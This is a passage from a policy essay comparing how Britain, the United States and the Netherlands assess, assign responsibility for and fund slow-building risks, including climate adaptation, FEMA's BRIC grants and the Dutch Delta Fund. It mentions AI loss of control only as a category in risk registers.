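Loss of control over AI doesn't fit easily on either list. It would be a distinct event, so it fits poorly in a document about gradual erosion. But assessors have no past disaster from which to estimate its likelihood, and they might leave its worst forms off the list of sudden emergencies as extreme and highly unlikely. A department can keep its own register of such risks, as the science and technology department does. But if the event would also shut hospitals and banks, the departments responsible for those need to plan from the same scenario.

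Planning for combined emergencies is another gap. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?*, published in November 2026, criticises most British plans for dealing with one crisis at a time and neglecting crises that happen together or set one another off. This criticism is slightly overstated, since the register contains eight linked scenarios, but these are of limited use until departments have planned for them. According to Williams (2026), a consultant's summary of the report also titled *Are we ready?*, the committee wants officials to test such combinations in the assessments and in national exercises, add emerging risks to the assessments, and adapt their preparations as a threat develops. Kasirzadeh's story of a cyberattack on a society already weakened by years of smaller harms would be a good combination to test.

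The most serious gap is in who has to act. The owner of an acute risk must assess it and make sure that plans exist for response and recovery. For chronic risks, the government has created a more limited duty, which requires the owner of an acute risk to provide evidence of how chronic risks affect that risk whenever officials update the register or the classified assessment. The department responsible for flooding, for example, has to take account of climate change.

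This rule is sensible and takes little effort, and it makes emergency planners look at trends they might otherwise leave to someone else. But it does not require anyone to reduce those trends, and it has no effect on a slow harm that never contributes to an emergency. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could continue for decades even if every owner of an acute risk complied fully.

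Some slow risks get more attention. The government published a separate assessment of how biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse could threaten national security. It then commissioned a three-year research program on indicators and early warning systems. AI's slower effects could be studied in the same way, but the *Chronic Risks Analysis* does not require any department to do so.

### The American 30-year assessment

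The United States has tried sorting risks by their severity instead of their speed. In December 2022, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of its annual defense bill. The act required the Secretary of Homeland Security, working with the head of FEMA, to report on dangers that could set back human civilization worldwide or cause human extinction. The report had to include expert estimates of the risk over the next 30 years, and a new one is due every 10 years. The act also required a strategy to protect civilians in a catastrophe and an exercise to test it.

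RAND, an American research organization, carried out the assessment and published it in October 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. It covers asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, and AI. Sudden and slow dangers therefore appear together, unlike in Britain. The AI chapter also covers both kinds, considering how AI could worsen other hazards, such as pandemics and nuclear war, and how it could destabilize economies and governments or leave people disempowered.

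This design solves the problem of the short horizon, but it covers only global catastrophes. A long decline in one country's job market or public trust would not qualify, although it could do enormous damage there. Ten years is also a very long interval between assessments of AI. It may suit supervolcanoes, whose yearly risk hardly changes, but an AI chapter from 2024 could remain the latest assessment under the act until the early 2030s.

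The regular American threat assessment covers a much shorter period. In its annual report to Congress, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) concentrates on the most direct and serious threats "primarily during the next year". If both schedules hold, Congress will receive ten of these annual reports for every report that covers the next 30 years.

### One list or two

The main argument for a single list is that ministers would have to compare slow risks directly with emergencies. With separate documents, they can respond to the register and treat the long-term analysis as background reading. A single list would also make it harder to overlook a risk, such as loss of control over AI, that doesn't fit clearly into either category.

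A single list needs a common method, however, and neither British method suits every risk. On the five-year scale, slow risks would rank near the bottom for impact, and ministers could cite an official score as a reason to postpone them. If officials used workshops for everything, emergency services would lose the specific scenarios they use to decide how many beds or water tankers to prepare. The American assessment avoids some of these problems by covering only six hazards and describing each in its own terms, which would be harder with more than a hundred.

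Separate methods for acute and chronic risks therefore seem right, but the duties attached to them need not be so unequal. In a July 2026 House of Lords debate, one speaker called for a planned defense readiness bill to cover both the acute risks in the register and the "slow-burn threats" in the chronic analysis. A modest version of this idea would give each chronic risk a responsible department, a few published indicators and a review date. Nobody can yet show that this would change decisions. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* is less than two years old, and the government has published no evaluation of whether it changed what any department did.

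The government also needs a rule for moving AI risks between the two lists or placing them on both. A simple test would be whether a specific emergency has become plausible within the register's two- or five-year period. Under that test, the government would have had to consider adding a loss-of-control scenario to the register once it decided to build a team to respond to one.

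## Who is made responsible for the slow risk

A department responsible for a slow risk may have no power over the people whose decisions make it worse. Flood damage to homes, for example, depends partly on where local councils allow building and what the finance ministry will pay for. Lawmakers have dealt with this in different ways. The United States has one agency for all hazards, the Netherlands has a commissioner who plans decades ahead for floods and droughts, and the UK has an independent committee on climate change whose reports ministers must respond to.

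### One agency for every hazard

President Jimmy Carter created FEMA in 1979 by combining disaster programs from several departments. After the agency responded poorly to Hurricane Katrina, Congress passed the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006. The act made FEMA responsible for protecting the country from all hazards, including terrorism, through preparedness, protection, response, recovery and mitigation. Mitigation in this law includes lasting work to lower long-term risks, so FEMA's mandate covers slow-building hazards.

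Under the 2006 law, the president appoints FEMA's administrator with the Senate's approval. The administrator reports to the Secretary of Homeland Security but is also the president's main adviser on emergency management, and may take recommendations to Congress after informing the secretary.

FEMA gets most of its leverage from money. A state needs a FEMA-approved mitigation plan to qualify for some disaster grants, and a town must regulate building in its floodplain before its residents can buy federal flood insurance. During a declared disaster, FEMA can also direct other federal agencies to help. But it cannot zone land, impose a national building code or order a village to move.

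It cannot start most disaster relief by itself either. Normally a governor or tribal leader asks for a declaration, and the president decides. The definition of a major disaster in the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, lists hurricanes, earthquakes and even drought, but not erosion or sea-level rise. The list is not exhaustive, but gradual erosion fits the definition badly, which is part of the problem in Alaska.

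A single agency has an advantage because staff who see why houses failed in one flood can change the rules for rebuilding before the next. However, the 2006 law does not say how much long-term risk FEMA must remove, or by when. FEMA's managers and the people who set its budget therefore largely decide how to balance slow risks against emergencies.

### The Dutch Delta Commissioner

The Netherlands separated long-term water planning from emergency response. After a North Sea flood killed more than 1,800 people there in 1953, the government appointed a Delta Committee, whose plans led to the dams and storm barriers of the southwest. In 2007 it appointed a second committee, led by Cees Veerman, a former agriculture minister, although no new flood had forced it to. In 2008 this committee advised the country to prepare for a sea-level rise of 0.65 to 1.3 meters by 2100, and it proposed a permanent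 program with its own law, fund and director.

Wim Kuijken became the first Dutch Delta Commissioner in 2010, and the Delta Act gave the post a legal basis in 2012. The government appoints the commissioner by royal decree. Every year the commissioner drafts a Delta Program with the ministries, provinces, municipalities and water boards, which are regional authorities that maintain dikes and levy their own taxes. The program lists measures against flooding and water shortages, with a timetable and expected costs. The responsible minister sends it to parliament on budget day, the third Tuesday of September, so members receive the long-term plan with next year's budget. A separate Delta Fund, covered in the next section, pays for national work.

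The commissioner has little formal power and can neither make a water board strengthen a dike nor stop a town from building on low ground. The minister, who answers to parliament, can change the draft. But the commissioner can bring the parties together and say publicly each year which work is late. Separately, Dutch law has set a standard since 2017 for each stretch of the main flood defenses, which the responsible authorities must meet by 2050. The standards aim to keep each protected resident's yearly chance of dying in a flood at or below 1 in 100,000.

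In the Netherlands, regional safety authorities handle evacuations, so a storm should not pull the commissioner's staff away from the plan. FEMA does not separate emergency response from long-term planning in this way. But the Dutch design depends on habits of cooperation that the water boards have built up over centuries, and in a country without them it might produce little more than an annual report. Its results are also hard to judge because the program has not yet faced a storm surge as large as the one in 1953.

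### An adviser that ministers must answer

The UK government and the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland appoint the chair and members of the UK's Climate Change Committee, which reports to their legislatures. The committee runs no programs and cannot make policy or fine anyone. Its influence comes from duties that the *Climate Change Act 2008* places on ministers.

The *Climate Change Act 2008* originally required emissions in 2050 to be at least 80 percent below their 1990 level. In 2019, Parliament changed the target to net zero, which means that the UK must remove as much greenhouse gas as it still emits. Because 2050 is several elections away, the Act divides the path into five-year carbon budgets, each of which is a legal limit on net emissions over the period. The process runs as follows:

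1. The committee recommends a level for the next budget. For the seventh, which covers 2038 to 2042, it did so in February 2025.
2. Ministers choose a level, which can be higher or lower than the committee's, as ECIU's *Analysis*, a briefing from a British energy and climate think tank, explains. If they depart from the advice, the *Climate Change Act 2008* requires them to publish their reasons.
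3. Both houses of Parliament vote, about 12 years before the period begins. In June 2026 Miliband (2026), the energy secretary, proposed 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that puts all greenhouse gases on one scale. That is about 87 percent below 1990 levels and in line with the committee's advice. TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) records that the House of Commons approved it by 329 votes to 93.
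4. Ministers publish the policies with which they intend to meet the budgets.
5. The committee reports to Parliament every year on progress, and the government must reply. After the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2025) came out in June 2025, the UK government set out its plans for responding to 43 recommendations.
6. When a period ends, ministers publish the final count. If emissions exceeded the budget, they must explain why and present plans to make up the excess later.

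The seventh budget averages 107 million tonnes a year, about a quarter of what the UK emitted in 2025. Setting it so early gives companies time to plan, but most of the ministers who approved it will have left office before it begins. The yearly report partly makes up for this, because the ministers in office have to explain current delays.

The duty to reply is modest. In a guide to how it monitors adaptation, the Climate Change Committee (2026) notes that the government need not accept its exact recommendations and can choose another route to the same goal. But ministers must put an answer to each recommendation before Parliament, and in its next report the committee follows up on the ones they accepted.

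### What the courts have enforced

Campaigners can also ask the High Court to review whether ministers have done what the Act requires. In July 2022, the court ruled that the government's Net Zero Strategy was unlawful. Officials had calculated that the policies they could quantify would deliver about 95 percent of the cuts needed for the sixth carbon budget, but they had not told the minister how much each policy would contribute. The government had not given Parliament enough detail either. The government wrote a new plan, and in May 2024 the court ruled that this one was also unlawful. The minister had assumed that every policy would work in full, without enough information about the risk that some would not.

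The government published the replacement, the Carbon Budget and Growth Delivery Plan, in October 2025. Both rulings concerned the information behind the plans, and the judges did not decide which policies the country should have. No court has had to deal with a missed carbon budget, because the UK has met all three that have ended. It is unclear what a judge would do if ministers missed one, beyond ordering them to produce the explanation and new plans that the Act already requires.

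However, the High Court rejected a challenge to the government's climate adaptation program in October 2024. Friends of the Earth and two men who said climate change had harmed them argued that the program was unlawful, partly because its objectives were too vague to measure. The Act requires the program to have objectives, but the judge found that it leaves ministers wide discretion over how specific to make them.

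### Emissions and adaptation under one Act

The rulings on emissions and on adaptation reflect a difference in the Act, which covers both the causes of climate change and its effects but sets different duties for each.

| | Emissions | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term target in law | Net zero by 2050 | None |
| Five-yearly step | A carbon budget that Parliament approves | A risk assessment, then a program with objectives that ministers choose |
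| Committee's progress report | Every year | Every two years |
| If the country falls short | Ministers must explain and plan to make up the excess | The Act sets no level to fall short of |

The Act therefore allows a rare natural comparison between the two subjects. They share a country, a committee and governments, and have had the same number of years to make progress.

UK emissions have halved since 1990. The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) puts them at 407 million tonnes in 2025, 1.8 percent lower than in 2024. The UK is well on track for the fourth carbon budget, which runs to 2027, and has credible policies for the fifth.

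The outlook after that is worse. Under the Paris Agreement, the global climate treaty, the UK has promised to cut emissions by at least 68 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, to 291 million tonnes or less. The committee judges that plans with few or no risks would cut emissions only to 356 million tonnes. That is about 11 million tonnes better than its assessment a year earlier, but the pace of cuts would still have to almost double to meet the target. Credible plans cover 44 percent of the required reductions, and the government has no policies for 17 percent.

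The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in adapting to climate change* (2025) assesses 46 adaptation outcomes, such as towns that can withstand floods and hospitals that still work in a heatwave. It rated delivery as good for none of them, partial for 6, limited for 19 and insufficient for 12, and lacked the data to judge the other 9. Policies and plans scored slightly better, with good ratings for 3 of the 46 outcomes. Most scores had not changed since 2023, but the rating for plans against river and coastal flooding had fallen because the government had lowered the targets of its flood defense program.

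Nearly 3,000 people in England died from heat in the summer of 2022, and the Climate Change Committee estimates that heat deaths could exceed 10,000 in an average year by 2050. In its *Government response to the Climate Change Committee 2025 adaptation progress report* (2025), the UK government accepted that it needed to do more.

The Climate Change Committee's next progress report on adaptation is not due until 2027, but in May 2026 the committee published detailed advice called *A Well-Adapted UK*. Carbon Brief's *CCC* (2026) reports that Baroness Brown, who chairs the committee's adaptation work, said at the launch that the country had made very strong progress on emissions since 2008 but had done "nothing like enough" about the effects of climate change. The committee estimates that its proposals would need around £11 billion of investment a year. Without more adaptation, it expects climate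 change to cost the equivalent of £60 billion to £260 billion a year by 2050.

### How much of the difference comes from the law

The gap is not enough to conclude that binding targets work and non-binding ones do not, because several other explanations are at least as plausible for part of it.

The most obvious is electricity, which produced almost half of the cut in emissions since 2008 as coal plants closed and renewable power grew. The owners of a few dozen power stations can transform a sector in a way that millions of homeowners cannot. Farming and land use come under the same carbon budgets, but their emissions have not fallen significantly in recent years. Electricity now accounts for only 7 percent of remaining emissions, so the next two budgets will be a much harder test of the law. Part of the fall in emissions since 1990 also came before the Act.

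Emissions are also easier to measure than adaptation. A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same whether it comes from a car or a steelworks, so one national total can describe progress. No such unit covers heat deaths, flooded roads and failed harvests. The National Trust, a conservation charity, asks in *Making climate adaptation matter* why nobody has identified a "net zero" for adaptation. Parliament may have given emissions a binding target because they were easier to count, and perhaps easier to cut. Kulveit and colleagues describe humans gradually losing influence over institutions, and that loss has no agreed unit either.

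Adaptation also forces politicians to choose whom to protect. The Council for Science and Technology (CST), which advises the prime minister, points out that protecting every place against every risk would cost more than it is worth. Some towns will stay exposed, and some landowners will lose the right to build. Stronger buildings cost more up front and the savings come later, as with the mayor's flood project. Cutting emissions also has early costs, but cheaper technology and an international treaty have helped.

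The committee's two sets of ratings are not really comparable either. A country could halve its emissions and get credit for the national total even if its plans for farming were weak, but adaptation has no total in which a strong sector can offset a weak one. The committee is also asking for measurable adaptation targets, which is a reason for some caution about its account of why adaptation has failed.

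The government's own plan of October 2025 is better evidence for the effect of binding targets. On paper, the plan meets the sixth carbon budget, which the Act enforces, but misses the 2030 promise under the Paris Agreement, which the Act does not enforce. Ministers say they are committed to both. This suggests that officials worked back from the legal limit, although it is also easier to promise cuts for the 2030s than for the next four years. The plan relies on machines and other engineered methods of removing carbon dioxide from the air for 17 percent of the reductions between 2031 and 2037, but gives little detail on how they would achieve this. A binding target can therefore make a government write a plan that meets the target on paper, but it does not ensure that the plan is realistic.

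Some adaptation work has also gone better without a national target in law. The higher ratings for plans are mostly in regulated industries, such as the railways, or in state-funded work, such as flood defense. In both cases someone has a clear job and a budget. Water companies are missing their targets for leaks, but having those targets let the committee show the failure, and it lowered their rating. For nearly all other outcomes, the government has not made clear which indicators matter or what level they should reach.

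The law does give ministers one way to compel action on adaptation. They can require infrastructure operators and similar bodies to report how they manage climate risks. The latest reports helped raise three ratings, for how the water, energy and transport industries deal with their dependence on one another. The improvement was mainly in understanding, and the committee says the industries still need to manage those links better.

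In October 2025, Baroness Brown asked the government for clearer, more ambitious and measurable adaptation objectives, according to Envirotec's *CCC calls on government to urgently raise ambition levels* (2025). The 2026 advice proposes 39 targets. One would keep classrooms between 16 and 25 degrees Celsius by 2050, and another would equip all emergency services for every kind of weather by 2030. Targets like these could make ministers easier to hold to account, even without a single national number. Parliament would still have to decide whether to make them binding, and it would need to be selective, because with 39 legal limits officials might concentrate on whichever were cheapest to meet. A heat target for schools would also do nothing for care homes.

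### The campaign to repeal the Act

Both main parties supported the Act for most of its life. A Labour government introduced it, and Theresa May's Conservative government strengthened it. In September 2026, the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee, a committee of MPs, reported in *Zero sum game* (2026) that this consensus had broken down. The committee attributes the breakdown to a gas price shock and the rising cost of living, which it says led people to blame the move to clean energy for a crisis that dependence on fossil fuels had caused.

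The Conservatives, now in opposition, announced in October 2025 that they would repeal the Act. In *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025), the party argues that the Act forces ministers to adopt policies that raise energy bills, make families poorer and drive industry out of Britain, while emissions worldwide keep rising. The party would replace the Act with an energy strategy that puts low prices first, and it argues that cheap electricity would itself persuade people to switch to electric products. The BBC's *Tories pledge to scrap landmark climate legislation* reports that Kemi Badenoch, the party's leader, also blamed the law for red tape.

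Similar objections came up when Parliament considered the seventh budget. The House of Lords passed an amendment of regret by 61 votes to 60, but this did not block the budget. UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) lists the complaints, which include higher energy prices, fewer livestock and emissions moving to countries with dirtier energy.

Ward, of the London School of Economics, responded that Badenoch's announcement included no supporting analysis and made many false claims. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025) adds that Badenoch offered no replacement for the legislation. A strategy would not bind ministers as the Act does. But some of the critics' points have substance. Industrial emissions fell in 2025 largely because blast furnaces at the Port Talbot steelworks had closed, and if Britain imports the steel instead, some of those emissions have moved abroad. An electric furnace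 is under construction at Port Talbot, so the loss of production may be temporary.

The Climate Change Committee partly agrees with the critics about bills. It wants the government to take the remaining policy costs off electricity bills, and it accepts that many homes would not currently save money by switching to a heat pump alone. But it calculates that the recent rise in fossil fuel prices after the war in Iran raised costs almost four times as much for a typical household with a gas boiler and a petrol car as for one with a heat pump and an electric car. The Act sets limits but leaves ministers to choose how to meet them, so repealing it would not by itself remove the charges on bills, which come from separate policies.

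The argument about global emissions is harder to settle. The UK produces only about 1 percent of them, so its cuts cannot make much difference to the climate. Supporters think its example matters more. The Climate Change Committee's *Climate action* names Denmark, France, Mexico, Sweden and New Zealand among the countries that have since passed climate laws, many modeled on the British one. It is difficult to know what those countries would have done without the British example.

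Repeal of the Climate Change Act 2008 is unlikely before the next general election, due by August 2029. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, recommitted the UK to the 2050 net zero target at the UN climate summit in Turkey in November 2026 (Wingate and Lloyd, 2026, *Burnham commits to 2050 net zero target and working with others*). In September, UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026) listed a repeal proposal by Andrew Bowie, a Conservative MP. UK Parliament's *Climate Change Act 2008 (Repeal) Bill* (2026) also records a private member's bill, and such bills seldom become law without government support.

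A future government with a majority could repeal the Act like any other law. The critics' case is almost entirely about emissions, but repealing the whole Act would also end the duty to assess climate risks every five years and publish an adaptation program, unless Parliament put that duty into another law.

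## How prevention is paid for

An institution with a duty to reduce a slow-building risk can do little without money, and the source of the money influences which work gets done. In the United States, a state usually gets its largest federal grants for flood protection just after a flood. The Netherlands pays for dikes from a fund budgeted about 14 years ahead.

### The Disaster Relief Fund

Most of what FEMA spends on disasters comes from the Disaster Relief Fund. Congress adds money every year, and unspent money stays in the fund. After a bad season, Congress often adds more through a supplemental appropriation, a spending law outside the regular budget. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Disaster Relief Fund State of Play*, FEMA has begun every fiscal year since 2023 expecting to run short of money for major disasters, even though Congress gave the fund at least as much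 as FEMA had requested.

The arrangement works tolerably well for emergencies. Hurricane seasons are unpredictable, but Congress seldom refuses money to people whose homes are underwater. It works less well for prevention, which draws on the same fund. When the fund runs low, FEMA switches to "immediate needs funding", under which it keeps paying for rescue, shelter and direct help to survivors but postpones new commitments to rebuilding and mitigation. It did this in August 2023 and again in August 2024. Each time, it was reasonable to delay work on a levee for a few weeks to help families without a roof, but the same reasoning postpones prevention whenever the fund runs low.

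### Grants that follow the flood

FEMA's main source of mitigation money has long been the Hazard Mitigation Grant Program. As the Congressional Research Service (2019) explains, the program pays for protective work during reconstruction, and a state normally becomes eligible when the president declares a major disaster there. The size of the grant depends on how much federal assistance the disaster requires. FEMA sets the maximum for a state with an approved mitigation plan at:

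- 15 percent of the first $2 billion of assistance;
- 10 percent of the next $8 billion;
- 7.5 percent of anything above $10 billion, up to $35.333 billion.

If a hurricane leads to $5 billion of assistance, the state can receive up to $600 million, with $300 million based on the first $2 billion and $300 million on the remaining $3 billion. The formula counts assistance only up to $35.333 billion, which limits the grant to $3 billion.

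A state with an "enhanced" plan, which has to meet stricter requirements, can receive up to 20 percent of the assistance. In the example, that would be $1 billion, an extra $400 million. The state must have the plan in place before the disaster. Under federal regulations (eCFR), the federal government pays no more than 75 percent of a project's cost, so the state and its towns would have to find at least $200 million themselves to use the full $600 million.

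If two states have equally dangerous rivers and only one floods, that state can get $600 million for prevention, while the other gets nothing from the program until it has its own disaster. Across the country, the money peaks after the worst years and goes to the states where the disasters happened. This makes some sense, because a place that has flooded once may well flood again, and raising a house is easier when its owner has to rebuild it anyway. But the formula ties prevention funding to past damage, which is a poor guide to hazards that are still growing.

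According to HSToday, GAO found that forecasts put 97 percent of counties in the contiguous United States at a dangerous level of heat at least once between 2018 and 2024. But no president has ever declared a major disaster for extreme heat, so even lethal heatwaves have not triggered the mitigation grants that follow such a declaration. The eroding villages in Alaska have much the same problem. A state can usually spend its grant on other hazards and in other places, but a village would then depend on a disaster elsewhere in the state and on the state choosing to help.

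The formula also sets only a ceiling. The Congressional Research Service's *Funding for FEMA Hazard Mitigation Assistance in 2025* lists the ceilings for three disasters the president declared in February and March 2025, after severe storms in Kentucky, West Virginia and Oklahoma. They total $81.8 million. By mid-January 2026, FEMA had committed about $740,000 of that, all to Kentucky.

### Six percent for prevention

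Congress tried to loosen the link between prevention funding and past disasters with the Disaster Recovery Reform Act of 2018. For each major disaster, the president may now set aside an amount equal to 6 percent of what the government expects to spend under seven sections of the Stafford Act. If all $5 billion in the earlier example fell under those sections, the set-aside would be $300 million. The money goes into a national pool, and any state can apply for a grant from it without waiting for a disaster of its own.

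FEMA distributed the money through its Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC) program, which began in fiscal year 2020. The 2021 infrastructure law added $200 million a year from 2022 to 2026. The set-aside still grew and shrank with disaster spending, even though the grants no longer had to follow the disasters. COVID-19 caused an especially large increase, because the president had declared a major disaster in every state. FEMA offered $500 million in the first round, $2.295 billion in the third and $1 billion in the fourth.

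Over those four rounds, applicants requested about $15.7 billion and FEMA had $4.8 billion to offer, as the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA’s Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026) shows. FEMA selected 1,940 applications. In the last round, flood control was the largest category, with $395 million for 28 projects, according to FEMA's *Funding Boosted from President Biden’s Investing in America Agenda*. Projects mainly about extreme heat were rare here too, making up less than 1 percent of the 1,235 BRIC projects GAO examined to which FEMA had committed money.

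Analysts at Headwaters Economics, a research group in Montana, found that the early rounds favored coastal states and places with enough staff to prepare a complicated application. A small town might have to hire an engineer before it knew whether it would get any money, and then find a quarter of the project's cost. The law guarantees each state a minimum, but this can be as low as $575,000 a year. BRIC's competition therefore favored places that were good at applying, while the post-disaster program favors those that have recently had a disaster.

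BRIC was also slow. Selecting a project does not commit FEMA to pay for it, and a town can take months or years to get permits and settle the terms of a grant. *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (2026), a post on the federal-agency blog Bureaucracy Times, quotes GAO's figures for the program. By March 2025, FEMA had awarded 1,245 grants worth about $2.5 billion, but had reimbursed only $62 million and closed out 37 projects. About 700 more applications, worth $2.2 billion, were waiting for a decision. The typical review took seven to nine months.

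### The cancellation of BRIC

On April 4, 2025, FEMA announced that it was ending the program, which it called wasteful, ineffective and political. It said undistributed money would return to the Disaster Relief Fund or the Treasury. In May, Cameron Hamilton, then FEMA's acting head, told a congressional committee that the agency had freed funds set aside for projects "that would not take place for many years". This described the backlog fairly, but it is also true of most work on slow risks, so the same reason could be given for taking money back from almost any long-term fund.

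FEMA's accounts for June showed $4.071 billion moving from BRIC back to disaster relief. In July, 20 states sued. FEMA's new acting head told the court that the agency had not ended the program, "contrary to publicity otherwise". Judge Richard Stearns was not persuaded, and on August 5 he barred FEMA from spending the BRIC money on anything else while the case continued (*Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). He noted that the relief fund already held more than the reserve FEMA considered necessary for new disasters, and that the government could ask him to release money if an unprecedented disaster occurred.

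The final ruling came on December 11. Stearns (2025), in *Memorandum and Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment*, found the cancellation unlawful on three main grounds:

- The law that reorganized FEMA after Hurricane Katrina made mitigation one of its core functions. A related provision forbids any substantial reduction of those functions unless Congress passes a law allowing it, and closing the largest pre-disaster program without a replacement was such a reduction.
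- The 2024 spending law did not allow FEMA to move money between grant programs. Congress had provided these funds for BRIC, so FEMA could not use them for relief after disasters.
- FEMA had withheld money that it was obliged to offer, including the minimum for each state and the $200 million a year from the infrastructure law.

The government had argued that FEMA could take the set-aside back for relief, because a clause in the Stafford Act bars the set-aside from reducing the money otherwise available for post-disaster grants. Stearns replied that, on that reading, FEMA could never spend the set-aside on prevention, because any such spending leaves less for relief.

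Stearns's ruling did not order FEMA to fund any particular project. FEMA may still replace BRIC with another mitigation program, and the administration may ask Congress to abolish BRIC. The ruling also could not undo the delay. Some projects had expired by December, and others had lost additional funding or local partners.

FEMA kept the money in the mitigation account but did not reopen the program, so the states went back to court. In March 2026, Stearns (2026), in *Order to Enforce the Court's Summary Judgment Order*, gave FEMA 21 days to invite applications for the round it had canceled. He accepted that layoffs and a budget freeze explained some of the delay. FEMA (2026) told applicants that it would resume full support for BRIC only after a lapse in its regular funding ended. A program with billions in a protected account can therefore still stall because its staff depend on the yearly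 budget.

FEMA (2026) met the deadline by opening a $1 billion funding round on March 25, covering fiscal years 2024 and 2025. No applicant may receive more than 15 percent of the total, which should limit how much the most experienced states can win. In a May letter, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) objected to conditions they considered unrelated to disasters and possibly unlawful, such as requiring applicants to submit résumés.

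Applications closed on July 23. FEMA does not appear to have announced any winners by early December 2026, and if reviews take as long as they used to, the first awards will come in spring 2027. Some older projects are moving again. Aberdeen and Hoquiam, two small cities on Washington State's coast, had expected $84 million for levees, according to The Daily World's *FEMA required to restore billions in disaster mitigation funding* (2026). In July, The Daily World's *FEMA fails to deliver already approved funds for Aberdeen-Hoquiam* (2026) reported that the project would get $12.35 million less than FEMA had awarded. FEMA has since authorized $34.65 million for the western part of the Hoquiam levee, according to the City of Hoquiam's *FEMA Authorizes $34.65M BRIC Grant for Hoquiam's North Shore Levee West*.

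FEMA still pays for some prevention. *FEMA commits $1.3B to disaster recovery, resilience* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the agency announced about $1.3 billion in funding in late October. Towns and states can apply for $400 million of this for flood projects, and just under $900 million went to grants that covered both recovery and mitigation. But CBS News' *FEMA backlog causes delays in Southern California infrastructure projects* reported in November that the agency was behind on approving major projects to protect against floods, fires, earthquakes and landslides.

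The states appear to have won the case for good, since a timeline in the Oregon Department of Justice's *FEMA Disaster Mitigation Grants* lists no appeal. But the victory mainly protects money FEMA had already reserved. BRIC had about $5.1 billion available as of April 2026, but FEMA had set nothing more aside since March 2025, and the extra money from the infrastructure law ended with fiscal year 2026. Unless the president resumes the set-aside or Congress provides new funds, BRIC could run out of money within a few years even if FEMA complies with every court order.

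### What a dollar of prevention saves

In their lawsuit, the states also argued that prevention saves money. They cited an estimate that each dollar of federal mitigation grants avoids about $6 of losses, for total savings of $157.9 billion, as Bloomberg Government's *FEMA’s Gutting of Disaster Mitigation Program Ruled Unlawful* (2025) reports. The estimate comes from the National Institute of Building Sciences, a nonprofit that Congress established. Its 2019 study covered a little over two decades of grants by FEMA and two other federal agencies, at a total cost of roughly $27 billion. The estimated return was $7 per dollar for river floods, $5 for wind, and $3 each for earthquakes and wildfires. A separate part of the study estimated a return of $11 per dollar for adopting modern building codes.

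The researchers took a sample of projects for each hazard and modeled events of different severity, with and without the protection. They multiplied the difference in losses by the yearly chance of each event and added up the results over the life of the project. The losses included damaged property, interrupted business, and deaths and injuries, to which they assigned a money value. They then discounted future savings and divided the total by the cost:

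benefit-cost ratio = present value of avoided losses ÷ present value of costs

The result depends heavily on the discount rate and on how long the protection lasts. The mayor's flood project in the earlier example cost $400 million and saved an expected $50 million a year. Over 30 years at a discount rate of 7 percent, which FEMA required applicants to use for many years, the savings are worth about $620 million and the ratio of savings to cost is 1.6. Over 75 years at 2 percent, the savings are worth about $1.9 billion and the ratio is 4.8. The institute used a rate close to 2 percent, which is defensible for public works but helps explain its high figures.

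Federal law and FEMA policy allow these grants only for cost-effective projects, as GAO notes, and applicants generally had to show this with a benefit-cost analysis. The $6 is therefore an average over projects that had already passed a similar test, and spending another billion dollars would probably return less. The flood estimate also came mainly from buying and demolishing houses in floodplains, so it is weak evidence about levees. And a ratio based largely on property values favors expensive neighborhoods, because a wall in front of cheap houses avoids less damage in dollars, even if the people behind it would find it much harder to recover.

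Healy and Malhotra's estimate that prevention returns about $15 per dollar spent also supports funding it. Neither figure is precise enough to set a budget, but both studies found that prevention returns well over a dollar for each dollar spent. Their agreement is fairly convincing because one study modeled individual projects and the other used records of actual damage.

### The Dutch Delta Fund

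The Netherlands keeps most of its national flood protection money in the Delta Fund, separate from disaster relief. The Delta Act of 2012 created the fund. The Veerman committee had wanted to fill it from natural gas revenues and long-term loans, so that it would not depend on the yearly budget, but the government chose an ordinary contribution from the national budget. In recent years the fund has had about €1.3 billion to €2 billion a year to spend.

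The law limits what the minister may charge to the fund. The fund pays for national work against flooding and freshwater shortages, including running and maintaining the big dams and storm barriers as well as building new defenses. Lawmakers later added water quality. The fund also subsidizes the regional water boards when they strengthen the main dikes. The national government and the water boards each pay half of that program. The board doing the work contributes 10 percent of the cost of its own project, and all the boards together cover the other 40 percent.

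Compensation for flood victims comes from a different source than the money for dikes. After the July 2021 floods in the southern province of Limburg, the Dutch government compensated residents under a separate disaster law. Unlike in the United States, a bad flood can therefore strain the national budget without automatically draining the money for dikes.

The fund's budget shows planned income and spending about 14 years ahead, and officials add a year each time they update it. Parliament still approves the money one year at a time, so funding for later years is not guaranteed. But planning this far ahead lets a water board hire engineers and buy land for a dike that it will finish in the 2030s. Any cut also becomes visible early, because the minister has to show which projects will be delayed.

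Money left at the end of a year stays in the fund for later years. This matters because dike projects often run late, usually over permits, land or objections from residents. Officials also schedule more projects than the budget can cover, on the assumption that some will be delayed. An ordinary ministry that underspent as often would lose most of the money and might have trouble defending next year's request.

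A government that needs savings can still reduce its contribution to the fund or shift some of the costs to someone else. From 2011, during a period of austerity, an agreement required the water boards to pay a growing share of the work on the main dikes, most of which the national government had previously funded. The work was still funded, but more of the money came from regional taxes. Ring-fencing restricts what the money can be spent on but does not guarantee that the fund receives enough, and rising construction costs now make the 2050 safety standards harder to meet even with a steady budget.

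### Yearly budgets, set-asides and ring-fenced funds

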